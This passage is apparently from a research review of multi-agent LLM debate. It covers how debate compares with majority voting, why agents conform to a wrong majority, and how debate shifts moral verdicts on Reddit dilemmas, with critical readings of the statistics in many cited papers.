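In their one test of free text, Qwen agents summarised 30 news articles. Summaries are hard to put to a vote automatically, so they reported the score of the best-performing agent in each round. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, was 0.276 for an agent alone and 0.283 after three rounds of debate. ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account, went from 0.187 to 0.185. This fits the theory, but 30 articles is a small sample, and word overlap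 can't show whether an exchange made a reply more helpful or less harmful.

### The preference labels don't settle it

One of the seven benchmarks, HH-RLHF, involves values. Agents pick the response that people preferred, which is the alignment-labelling task that Li and colleagues used. Debate seems to have a small advantage here. Qwen scored 48.67% by vote and up to 50.67% by debate, and Llama 49.67% by vote and up to 54.00% by debate.

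But guessing would score 50%, and the test has only 300 pairs. Qwen gains six pairs and Llama gains 13, while the standard error of a single score near 50% is about 2.9 points, or nine pairs. Llama's 54% is about 1.4 standard errors above guessing and is the best of nine debate settings, so it could easily be luck. These differences don't show that debate helps with preference labels.

They don't show that debate fails to help, either. If agents are guessing, voting won't make them more accurate, and they may have few good reasons to share in a debate. The wording of the task may have contributed to the poor results, because Choi and colleagues asked which response was "more helpful and/or harmless". A refusal can be more harmless but less helpful, and the wording leaves unclear which quality should decide. Li and colleagues, who asked about helpfulness, got higher agreement from older models.

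The three GPT-4 agents did slightly better than guessing. Their vote scored 56.1%, and their debates scored 55.8% after one round, 55.8% after two and 54.6% after three. These differences are too small to be good evidence that debate helped or hurt.

### Giving better answers more influence

The theory implies that debate needs something to favour right answers. To see how much this could help, Choi and colleagues locked an agent's answer once it was correct, so other agents couldn't change it. Qwen's average rose to about 82% or more, compared with 77% for the vote. The method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answers. It also raises scores almost automatically, since an agent that guessed again each round would eventually hit the right answer and keep it.

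Two practical versions used the majority answer as a substitute for the truth. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each agent had a 30% chance of adopting that majority answer. With two rounds and fully connected agents, both versions raised the average from about 73% to about 76%, still slightly below a plain vote. These rules mostly limit the harm from debate by making it more like a vote.

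Several later papers accept the martingale result but argue that better-designed debates can escape it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to the model, so that an agent assesses the debate as well as counting answers. If training makes these critiques favour the right answer on average, accuracy should rise over the rounds. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the martingale result alongside a theory by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about hidden concepts behind the answers and prove that it can beat a vote under certain conditions. The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about what agents learn from one another, and which theory applies in practice depends on which assumptions real debates satisfy. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debates can depart from neutrality,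 and that they gained more when the opening answers included more correct proposals to build on.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to improve the opening answers and give agents a reason to favour the right ones. They first drew ten answers from a model and started the debate with five, chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. The share of debates that began with at least one correct answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. They also trained the agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to consider the other agents' confidence when revising their answers. If confident answers are more often right, and agents give them more weight, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

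The table gives averages over their six benchmarks in per cent, leaving out two subsets of MMLU that they also report separately.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with a diverse start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Diverse start, trained without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Diverse start, trained with confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

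Ordinary debate again scored lower than the vote, and the full method scored about two points higher than the vote. But the comparison favours debate in two ways. The vote counts five answers, while the debate with a diverse start draws ten answers and then has five agents revise for several rounds. Training also rewarded the agents for being correct, and the table has no vote among independent copies of the trained model. Some of the gain could come from extra answers or better agents instead of the exchange. The fairer comparison, between the last two rows, suggests that training with confidence adds about one or two points.

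A diverse start can also lower the share of right answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that it helps, but they assume that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers rises. If six of ten answers are right and the other four are all wrong in different ways, the five most diverse answers include only one right answer, so the share falls from 60% to 20%. On the full MMLU, the diverse start scored about two points below the vote for both models. Naturally occurring diversity was also very weakly correlated with gains from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

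Confidence would be harder to use in GVIC, because its free-text replies have no answer key for training confidence estimates. A highly vigilant agent might also express great confidence that a request is dangerous because the agent was prompted to assume danger.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct defence of debate in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They attribute its failures to the instructions agents receive. An agent told to win may mislead the judge, and agents told to reach agreement may drop the disagreements that would have revealed an error. Their alternative uses two agents and a judge, and starts a debate only when the agents disagree. Each agent looks for evidence the other missed, quotes it, and names a possible flaw in its own case. The judge reads the whole exchange. The agents don't revise answers together, so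 the success of this approach would only indirectly support a method like GVIC.

In a test of finding mistakes in GPT-4's responses, collaborative debate using GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 83.5 over ten runs, compared with 82.1 for consensus-seeking debate and 81.0 for the better model alone. Votes over repeated answers from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 model calls, and collaborative debate did better at the same budget. Most studies of debate lack this kind of equal-budget comparison.

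But their measure, F2, makes the result hard to interpret. It combines the share of mistakes that a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. About 62% of the responses contained a mistake, so a program that marked every response as wrong would find them all and score about 89, higher than any of these systems. A system may therefore get a higher F2 by issuing more warnings, without distinguishing good responses from bad ones more accurately.

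The advantage also depended on having two different and similarly capable models. When GPT-4o-mini worked with the weaker Mistral Small, the pair scored 79.4, below GPT-4o-mini alone. In a separate test, two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9, compared with 82.2 for one copy. The result for identical models is relevant to GVIC, whose agents are all copies of one model.

When two small models used the collaborative method, prompts designed to elicit harmful replies succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, compared with 20% to 23% when the same models used consensus-seeking debate. But the comparison didn't include a vote between the two models. It also didn't count needless refusals, so a system that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

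### The comparison missing from GVIC

Zou and colleagues didn't test how well the same graded agents would do without reading one another's replies. Since GVIC produces free text, the equivalent of a vote is to give the independent replies straight to the model that writes the final answer. That model would receive agent 1's directions for buying a crocodile alongside agent 5's warnings, and it could combine them without debate. The result might even be better, because the replies would be at their most varied. After three rounds, the agents may have dropped useful details that only one of them had included.

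GVIC's agents write about fifteen replies in total, so each of the five graded agents should produce three independent replies to match that amount of writing. The same model should then merge all fifteen, following the same instruction as in GVIC. Because the merging model would read three times as much as in GVIC while the agents would read no replies, an experimenter should also report the total tokens. A smaller version with one reply per agent would show whether the extra writing helps.

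If people rated the merged independent replies as highly as GVIC's, GVIC's 45% net win rate over a single agent would be evidence for graded prompts and merging, not for interval communication. If they rated GVIC's replies higher, the difference would measure what the exchange adds. Running both versions again with ungraded agents would show how much of any gain comes from vigilance.

The test would need more than the original 100 questions. If about half of the direct comparisons ended in a tie, roughly 200 questions would be needed for a net win rate of 10% to be two standard errors from zero. The raters should also see replies of similar length.

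## When does debate make answers worse?

In the model of Choi and colleagues, the gains and losses from debate cancel on average. In real debates the losses are sometimes larger.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of debate on 13 datasets covering knowledge, mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. The researchers sampled 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer and classified each by hand as one of four failures. A correct agent may give in to a wrong majority, the agents may reinforce an error they share, the discussion may get worse as it goes on, or the final step may miss a right answer that an agent already gave.

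### Four debates that go wrong

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) gives a sample question that can illustrate three of these. One party venue charges $200 plus $5 per guest for food. A second venue charges $25 per guest with food included. How many guests make the costs equal? Since 200 + 5n = 25n, the answer is 10. The replies in the next three examples are invented.

Suppose agent 1 correctly answers 10, while agents 2 and 3 both leave out the food, solve 200 = 25n and answer 8. After reading their matching solutions, agent 1 treats the food as irrelevant and changes its answer to 8, so no agent is left to correct the error.

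In another debate, all three agents answer 10 at first. Over the next few rounds, they repeat and rephrase one another and stop following the required format. In the last round, two of them end their replies by noting that both venues then cost $250. A program that takes the last number in each reply records 250 as the majority answer, although none of the agents reasoned incorrectly.

The final vote can also fail by itself. If the agents finish with 8, 10 and 40, no answer has a majority, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first answer returns 8.

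*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) describes a case in which all the agents shared an error. Several models were asked a question about the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads". They connected the song with West Virginia but treated West Virginia and Virginia as the same state, so they all gave the wrong answer. Because no agent offered a different answer, the debate could only confirm the mistake.

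Li, Duan and colleagues examined 100 failures. Shared errors made up 65 of them, missed right answers made up 17, and conformity and decay together made up the other 18. With only 100 cases, the 65% figure for shared errors could be off by about nine points either way.

However, these shares describe debates that failed, and a failed debate doesn't necessarily make answers worse. If every agent would have confused the two states when working alone, the debate failed to fix the error but didn't cause it. Given the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured between models' mistakes, one would expect a high proportion of shared errors. Measuring how often debate makes answers worse requires comparing the answers before and after the exchange.

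### When weaker models join the group

Wynn and colleagues made that comparison with groups of three agents running GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, in every possible combination. The agents answered alone, then debated for two rounds using a prompt based on Du and colleagues' prompt. The questions came from CommonSenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and from MMLU and GSM8K, with 100 drawn from each and five repetitions. The models differed widely in ability. On MMLU, a single GPT agent scored 82.6%, a Llama agent 55.6% and a Mistral agent 34.0%.

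Each cell below shows the accuracy of a majority vote, in per cent, before and then after the exchange.

| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 / 74.8 | 81.4 / 82.2 | 94.0 / 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 / 58.6 | 61.6 / 57.8 | 87.6 / 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 / 39.4 | 33.6 / 24.4 | 43.6 / 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 / 74.0 | 82.6 / 81.0 | 93.6 / 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 / 72.4 | 82.8 / 80.8 | 93.4 / 93.0 |
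| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 / 50.2 | 51.8 / 43.6 | 82.6 / 75.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 / 64.4 | 65.0 / 68.0 | 88.4 / 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 / 59.4 | 65.8 / 58.8 | 90.2 / 87.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 / 46.8 | 40.0 / 28.0 | 61.0 / 64.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 / 65.4 | 57.8 / 63.4 | 86.8 / 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. It fell by an average of 3.4 points on both CommonSenseQA and MMLU but rose slightly on GSM8K. The difference may be because an agent can check arithmetic itself, but has little besides the other agents' answers to go on for a common-sense question. Groups with at least one Mistral agent lost 3.2 points on average, and groups without one lost 0.6.

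Wynn and colleagues emphasise that debate can make answers worse even when the stronger models are in the majority. The best evidence is the group with two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, which lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on every task. But three Llama agents also lost 3.4 to 4.4 points with no weaker model present, so the Mistral agent seems to account for only about half of the loss. Two GPT agents with one Mistral agent lost at most 2.2 points, which is within the margins of error, so a majority of stronger models apparently prevents the loss only if those models are hard to persuade.

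Debate can also spread a strong agent's knowledge. One GPT agent and two Llama agents gained 3.0 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K by debating. But their 68.0% on MMLU was far below the GPT agent's solo score, so anyone who knew which model was best would have done better to use only that one.

Mixing models isn't harmful in itself. When Li, Duan and colleagues put different models of similar size into an ordinary debate, accuracy on three text datasets averaged 72.9%. That equals the best result from three copies of one model and is well above the worst, 63.6%. The problem in Wynn and colleagues' debates may be the large differences in ability between their models.

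Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual agents. In both rounds, more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right. Agents that had kept a correct answer in the first round resisted less in the second. A correct agent was most likely to switch when no other agent agreed with it, and less likely with each additional agent that agreed. The tendency varied a lot by model and task. On GSM8K, for example, Llama agents gave up correct answers much more readily than GPT or Mistral agents did.

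### One correct agent against two wrong ones

Agents can give in often while the group's accuracy hardly changes. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models judged whether another model's solution to a problem was correct, given the question and the reference answer. In a debate, three agents gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and revised for up to five rounds, stopping once they all agreed.

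When three copies of Qwen3-4B debated, a correct agent gave way to wrong arguments in 35% to 40% of the cases where the agents initially disagreed. Yet the debate's accuracy was 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy judging alone, a difference of about 500 more mistakes over 64,824 judgements.

These figures are compatible for two reasons. First, a debate that starts with agreement ends immediately, so only initial disagreements can change the outcome, and copies of one model probably agree on most solutions. Second, there are only two possible verdicts, so a correct agent facing two wrong ones has already lost the vote. If it gives in, the group loses its chance of a correction, but the verdict stays the same. The damage comes from cases where a correct majority changed its mind. The loss from the exchange may be slightly larger than 0.77 points, since a vote among the three copies might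 have beaten a single copy.

Four other small models also scored 0.7 to 2.6 points lower when debating copies of themselves than when judging alone. One mixed group combined judges that scored 87.8%, 86.0% and 76.9% alone. Their debate scored 84.5%, lower than either of the two stronger judges, even though those two formed a majority.

Laddha and colleagues think debate failed here because a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to discuss. They limit their conclusion to such verdicts and to this way of running a debate.

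### Why repetition persuades

Estornell and Liu offer a theory of why agents move towards the majority. They assume that an agent first works out what a question is about, then writes an answer that fits. If θ stands for one way of understanding the question q, the chance that an agent writes a new answer r′ after reading answers r₁ to r_n is proportional to

Σ_θ P(r′ | θ) P(q | θ) P(θ) × P(r₁ | θ) P(r₂ | θ) … P(r_n | θ)

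The part before the multiplication sign is what the agent would use if it worked alone. The rest has one factor for each answer the agent reads, and these factors give more weight to any understanding that makes those answers likely.

In the party example, suppose agent 1 initially favours the correct understanding, that food counts, by 4 to 1, and that each answer is three times as likely under the understanding that leads to it. When agent 1 rereads its own answer of 10, the odds rise to 12 to 1. Two answers of 8 then divide the odds by nine, to 4 to 3, so agent 1 still favours the correct understanding. A third answer of 8 lowers the odds to 4 to 9, and agent 1 now favours the wrong understanding.

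The third 8 may not be new evidence. If the agents are copies of one model, they may all have misread the question in the same way, but the formula counts each repetition in full. Each answer in this formula multiplies an agent's belief, rather than adding to it as in the model of Choi and colleagues, so the leading view can pull further ahead.

Estornell and Liu derive three results from this formula. As the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes their most likely understanding approaches zero. As the number of similar answers grows, the understanding they share determines the next answer, outweighing both the other answers and the question. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception. The first two results are about very large groups, so they don't show how strong the effect is with five agents. The same mechanism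 also strengthens a majority that is right, which may be why ordinary debate still beat a single agent in most of their tests. The theory gives a good argument little influence, because a reply can affect its reader only through the understanding it suggests.

One experiment tested the effect of numbers by having models read 11 answers and varying how many gave a chosen answer. The more answers agreed on it, the more likely a model was to repeat it. On arithmetic and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods, the chosen answer was always wrong, so its popularity can't have been a sign of its truth. This helps to interpret the finding that isolated agents give in most, which alone could mean only that agents tend to be isolated on hard questions, where they are already unsure.

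The theory also predicts that debate helps less when the opening answers are similar. The prediction held on three of the four benchmarks. It failed on arithmetic, where the similarity measure, which compares the meaning of texts, works poorly.

### Evidence that never arrives, and evidence that goes unused

Agents may also fail because the facts behind one agent's answer never reach the others. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separated this from failures to use facts that do arrive. They split the evidence for a question between agents in a way that let them calculate the correct prediction exactly.

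In the paper's simplest example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent will estimate a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. The agents therefore learn nothing from exchanging estimates, but they can settle the question by telling each other the connector types. In a larger version with more specifications to compare, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications to a final model gave the right answer in all 60.

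Agents may also not know which facts matter. In another task, one agent held a table of yes-or-no entries, and a second knew which entry was needed. With room for only 64 tokens, the agents got 74 of 100 answers right when the first sent entries without knowing which one was needed. Asking first raised this to 100. But one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, didn't include the request in 32 of 50 exchanges. Asking first had no advantage when a compact code let the whole table fit in the message.

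A model can fail to use information even when it receives all of it. Qwen3.5-27B answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly when given a full table of 1,024 entries, but it answered all 25 with eight times as much room for reasoning. The difference is only three questions, but the message was complete, so the errors must have come from failing to use it.

Chu and Shen used synthetic puzzles, but in an ordinary debate every agent has the whole question. An agent may still leave out its reasons. An unexplained refusal has the same weakness as the 50% estimate, since the others learn the conclusion but not the observation behind it. If agent 5 refuses because a message asks how to get around a neighbour's password, it has to point out that detail before agent 1 can take it into account.

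### Which remedies have evidence

Telling agents to prioritise correctness doesn't seem to stop them from abandoning correct answers during debate. Wynn and colleagues told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and instructed it to maximise the total. Agents abandoned correct answers about as often as they did without these instructions, and in many cases more often.

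Estornell and Liu instead changed what agents read between rounds. Quality pruning keeps the answers whose text is closest in meaning to the question. Diversity pruning keeps the answers that differ most from one another. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors in each answer and corrects them with as few changes as possible. They tested each remedy with six copies of a model over ten rounds. Averaging their results over four older models and four benchmarks gives these accuracies:

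| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 53.8 |
| Ordinary debate | 58.9 |
| Diversity pruning only | 56.2 |
| Quality pruning only | 57.3 |
| Misconception refutation only | 60.9 |
| All three | 62.5 |

Refutation was the only one of the three methods that helped on its own. Diversity pruning made agents less likely to echo the majority, but it was less accurate than ordinary debate in 13 of 16 cases, presumably because the most unusual answers are often wrong. The gain from refutation is hard to interpret because it requires extra model calls for every answer, and the study doesn't compare it with a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

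Debate is riskier when agents must oppose each other. Li, Duan and colleagues tested a debate in which one agent must challenge the other. On text questions, its average score was lower than a single agent's with all five models. The loss was 12.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.7 for the stronger Qwen2.5-14B. Giving agents different methods of reasoning also lowered the average on text questions with all five models, although it gave the best average on questions with pictures. Ordinary debate, by contrast, beat a vote over five answers by 0.5 to 1.3 points with four of the models and lost by 0.2 with the fifth.

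More rounds didn't help in that study, and Estornell and Liu doubt that adding models would correct a misconception from shared training data. When agents hold different facts, the structured discussion of Li, Naito and Shirado has the strongest results, because agents must state those facts before they vote. Remedies for missed right answers have been tested least. A designer could at least store the opening answers and check whether the final one improves on them.

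An agent that tries to mislead the group can also lead it to a wrong answer, but all the failures above can happen even when every agent is trying to help.

### From factual questions to harmful requests

All of these findings come from facts, reasoning or synthetic puzzles with known answers, and none of the five studies tested harmful requests. Conformity would extend to such requests only if agents treated the number of similar replies as evidence about harm. They might do this more than on factual questions, because they can't check a judgement about harm by redoing a calculation. The same concern applies to moral verdicts. Or they might do it less, because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests however someone argues for them. Refusals also tend to look alike, whereas helpful replies contain different advice. If a majority's influence comes from the similarity of its replies,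 three refusals might influence an agent more than three helpful replies.

GVIC could leave a cautious agent with no support from the agents it reads. Suppose someone asks how to read a neighbour's email, and the neutral agent 3 mistakenly helps. With five agents, the interval rule has the cautious agent 4 read agents 1 and 3, so it sees two replies that help and no refusal besides its own. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a correct agent was most likely to give in when it was isolated like this.

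If copies of a model have the same blind spots about harm, debate would not correct the errors they share. For example, if none of them has learned that mixing two cleaning products produces a toxic gas, the most vigilant agent might still refuse to help, but it couldn't give the others a reason to refuse too.

Assigning agents different levels of caution may affect their opening answers much more with some models than with others. When Laddha and colleagues told single judges to be lenient, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6%. Telling them to be strict lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, which was allowed to reason at length, from 87.6% to 75.7%. Qwen3-14B, which gave quick verdicts, stayed between 89.3% and 89.4% under six different personas. If vigilance prompts act in the same way, a model that is easily swayed by them would bring more errors into the debate. Copies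 of a model that barely responds to them might give nearly the same answers, and would then gain little from exchanging them.

The final merging step matters more for harmful requests, because one harmful part can make the whole reply harmful. A merged reply that includes both agent 5's warning and agent 1's instructions for opening the neighbour's inbox is still harmful. Researchers could identify which failures occur by labelling every agent's reply before and after each exchange as unsafe, needlessly unhelpful or acceptable. Counting the changes in each direction between labels would show whether the exchanges lead agents to abandon good replies, and labelling the merged reply would show whether merging loses the good ones that remain.

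## What happens to moral judgements when models debate?

A man in the UK has saved money to move house. His girlfriend wants him to spend thousands of pounds of it on a trip to Disneyland in Florida, and says refusing is a dealbreaker. People who know all the facts can still disagree about who is in the wrong, so there is no agreed answer to score a debate against.

Researchers instead measure consensus (whether the agents end up agreeing), stability (whether the verdict stays the same after a rerun, a reworded prompt or a different speaking order), and how well the verdict matches the views of some group of people. These measures can conflict. If half of the people asked blame the boyfriend and half don't, a group of agents that always reaches consensus can't represent that split.

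The match also depends on which people are used as the standard. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes repeats, with language models, of the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models shared the average human preferences but expressed them almost without exception, while people's answers were more graded. The match also varied with the language of the prompt.

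### A thousand disputes from Reddit

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) takes the Disneyland dispute and others like it from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and commenters decide who was at fault. Commenters can blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say that the post leaves out too much. Sachdeva and van Nuenen started with 3,272 posts from early 2025 and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most.

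The debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since replaced by newer models. In the synchronous debates, two models each gave a verdict and a short explanation at the same time, and continued for up to four rounds if they disagreed. The prompt prioritized the correct verdict over consensus. The table gives the results as percentages of the 1,000 dilemmas.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed verdict |
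|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 | Claude 28.2, GPT 3.1 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 38.5 | 11.5 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 | GPT 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

(The first three figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103, so one of them must be a slip.)

GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates with Gemini. The two models resolved 290 disagreements, so Gemini must have changed its verdict in at least 284 of them. Similarly, Claude alone must have changed its verdict in at least 214 of the 245 disagreements it resolved with GPT-4.1.

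This affected the groups' verdicts. In its opening verdicts, GPT-4.1 sided with the post's author in 79% to 85% of dilemmas, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. After debates with GPT-4.1, the agreed verdicts were distributed much like GPT-4.1's own. Someone who asked such a pair about a quarrel would therefore be told more often that the other person was to blame. Nothing suggests that GPT-4.1 was a better judge, and its verdicts look lopsided for posts chosen because commenters were split. But Sachdeva and van Nuenen don't compare the verdicts with the commenters', so the size of any bias is unknown.

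They also ran each model alone, with a prompt that didn't mention a debate. Gemini then sided with the author in only 26% to 27% of dilemmas, about half as often as in its opening debate verdicts. It gave those opening verdicts before reading any other model's reply, so the difference must come from the prompt. Comparing a model alone with a model in a group can therefore exaggerate the effect of the exchange.

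### Inertia, conformity and who speaks first

To measure what makes a model keep or change its verdict, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all these debates and to round-robin ones. For model m judging dilemma d, every possible verdict v gets a score:

score(v) = θ_mv + φ_dv + α_m · same(v) + γ_prev,m · n_prev(v) + γ_within,m · n_within(v)

The first two terms are the model's general tendency to give that verdict and the dilemma's tendency to elicit it. The term same(v) is 1 if the model gave verdict v in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α_m measures inertia. The last two terms measure conformity by counting how often other agents gave the verdict in earlier rounds and how many have already given it in the current round. The last count is always zero in synchronous debate. The probability of a verdict is e^score(v) divided by the sum of e^score over all five verdicts.

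The estimates are easier to read as odds ratios. Each figure below is the factor by which the odds of a verdict change, and 1 means no effect.

| Model | It gave this verdict last round | Another agent gave it in an earlier round | Another agent gave it earlier this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

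GPT-4.1 has both the highest inertia and the highest conformity, seemingly because it holds on to whichever verdict enters the conversation first, whether or not the verdict is its own. Suppose it is initially equally likely to blame the girlfriend or nobody. If it blames the girlfriend in round 1 of a synchronous debate and then reads that the other model blames nobody, it still favours its earlier verdict by 8.31 to 1.30, or about 6 to 1. If it instead speaks second in a round-robin debate, it has no earlier verdict to keep, and it favours the first speaker's verdict of "nobody" by about 9 to 1.

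The round-robin results fit this. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, but only about 40% did when the order was reversed. The two had agreed on 66% of dilemmas without seeing each other's answers, so Claude apparently became less likely to agree with GPT-4.1 after reading its reply. When Gemini spoke second, it agreed with either model about 90% of the time.

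When all three models debated in a round-robin, they reached consensus on nearly every dilemma, but the speaking order could change the verdict. The group sided with the author in over 70% of dilemmas when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A designer who cared only about consensus would choose round-robin debate and miss the influence of speaking order.

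The Disneyland dispute was one of these three-way debates. Gemini spoke first and blamed the girlfriend, while Claude and GPT-4.1 blamed nobody. Gemini held its position for two rounds. In the third, it conceded that she was allowed her priorities but blamed both partners, because the boyfriend hadn't looked for a compromise. In the fourth, it joined the others. No other agent had argued for blaming both partners, and that verdict looks more like a step towards the majority than a considered view.

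The statistical model uses only the agents' verdicts, not their arguments, so it can't distinguish an agent persuaded by a good reason from one copying its neighbour. It also has no term for an agent's stable opinion about a particular dilemma, which would therefore show up as inertia. But such opinions are unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's result. When judging alone, GPT-4.1 departed from its opening debate verdict on about 14% of dilemmas, so if it had judged afresh in each round, it should have changed its verdict more often than it did.

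The instructions affected how often the models changed their verdicts, but had little effect on which models changed them most. When a prompt made consensus as important as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often. GPT-4.1 showed the largest increase but remained the least flexible. The share of unresolved debates fell from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4% to 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but rose slightly for Claude and Gemini. The paper's text says that consensus didn't rise, which doesn't match its table. A prompt to convince the opponent had the opposite effect and left 15% to 24% of debates unresolved.

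Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran another 15,000 debates with open models. DeepSeek-V3.2 sided with the author in 91% of dilemmas and was slightly more inert than GPT-4.1. But it didn't share GPT-4.1's conformity. Seeing a verdict earlier in the round roughly halved the odds that it would give the same one. A designer therefore can't infer a model's conformity from its inertia. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its verdict most often, at 45%, yet failed to reach consensus in 28% to 31% of debates, compared with 8% to 15% for the 70B version. The 8B model often changed its verdict without settling on the other model's, so flexibility alone doesn't produce agreement.

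Each debate ran only once. The overall percentages should be fairly reliable because they cover 1,000 dilemmas, but the verdict on any single dilemma might differ on a second run.

### Shared values or just a shared verdict?

Two models can blame the same person for different reasons. To see whether the reasons also became more similar, Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a list of 48 values, such as personal autonomy, honest communication and empathy, taken from a larger catalogue that other researchers had built from real conversations with Claude. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each explanation and identified up to five values behind the judgement of who was at fault. The similarity of two explanations is the number of values they share divided by the total number of distinct values in the two. For example, two lists of five values with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

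When synchronous debates began with disagreement and ended in consensus, similarity rose by about 30% to 60%. For Claude and Gemini, for example, it rose from 0.27 to 0.43. In debates that never reached consensus, similarity rose by only 6% to 17%. GPT-4.1 tended to stress personal autonomy and boundaries, and models that switched verdicts after debating it often adopted those values. GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy from the other models.

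Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe this as a strong link between agreeing on values and agreeing on verdicts, but the verdicts could easily be shaping the stated values. A model that switches to "nobody is to blame", for whatever reason, then has to justify that verdict, and it has just read another model's justification. Their figures fit this explanation well. In rounds where two models agreed, the average similarity of their values was between 0.42 and 0.48, and most of those agreements came in the first round, before any exchange. Debates that began with disagreement and reached consensus ended between 0.42 and 0.45. So debate brought the models' stated values only about as close as they already were when the models happened to agree.

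Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When they told the models to emphasise empathy, the share of GPT-4.1's messages that invoked it rose from about 25% to 48%, and the shares for Claude and Gemini rose by roughly 9 to 12 points. But the debates lasted about as long as before, and the models changed their verdicts about as often. If the values in an explanation drove these decisions, one would expect such a large change in them to affect the debates more.

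The classifier is also noisy. Running Gemini 2.5 Flash twice on the same explanations gave lists of values with a similarity of only 0.64. Its lists had a similarity of 0.55 with GPT-5's and 0.53 with those of a human annotator, one of the two researchers, who labelled 100 explanations. Two classifiers reading the same text disagreed almost as much as two debaters who had reached the same verdict. Averages over hundreds of debates can still be informative despite this noise, but the score for a single debate means little. The pattern held when GPT-5 did the classifying. The classifier may also have inferred some values from the verdict itself, which would make agreeing explanations look more alike than they are.

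None of this rules out real persuasion. A better test would be to show a model either the other model's verdict alone or the verdict with its reasons, then ask it about a new dilemma that depends on the same value. If the reasons changed the model's priorities and not just its wording, it should judge the new dilemma differently only if it had seen the reasons.

### Copies of one model can drift together

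The Reddit debates were between different models, so one model's verdict could win. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found that debate also changes moral judgements when every agent is a copy of the same model, as in GVIC.

Six models judged classic dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to bring about a better overall result. Working alone, each model rated how acceptable the act was from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of a model were told to work towards consensus. They discussed the case for six rounds, and then each gave a private final rating. A higher rating counts as more utilitarian, meaning it puts the total benefit above the rule.

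Ratings were higher after discussion. The effect came from personal dilemmas, where someone directly harms a person, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating in these dilemmas by about 1.8. Ratings didn't change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch. All six models shifted, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 the most, but GPT-4.1 shifted only in groups of three. Groups of two and three didn't differ significantly overall.

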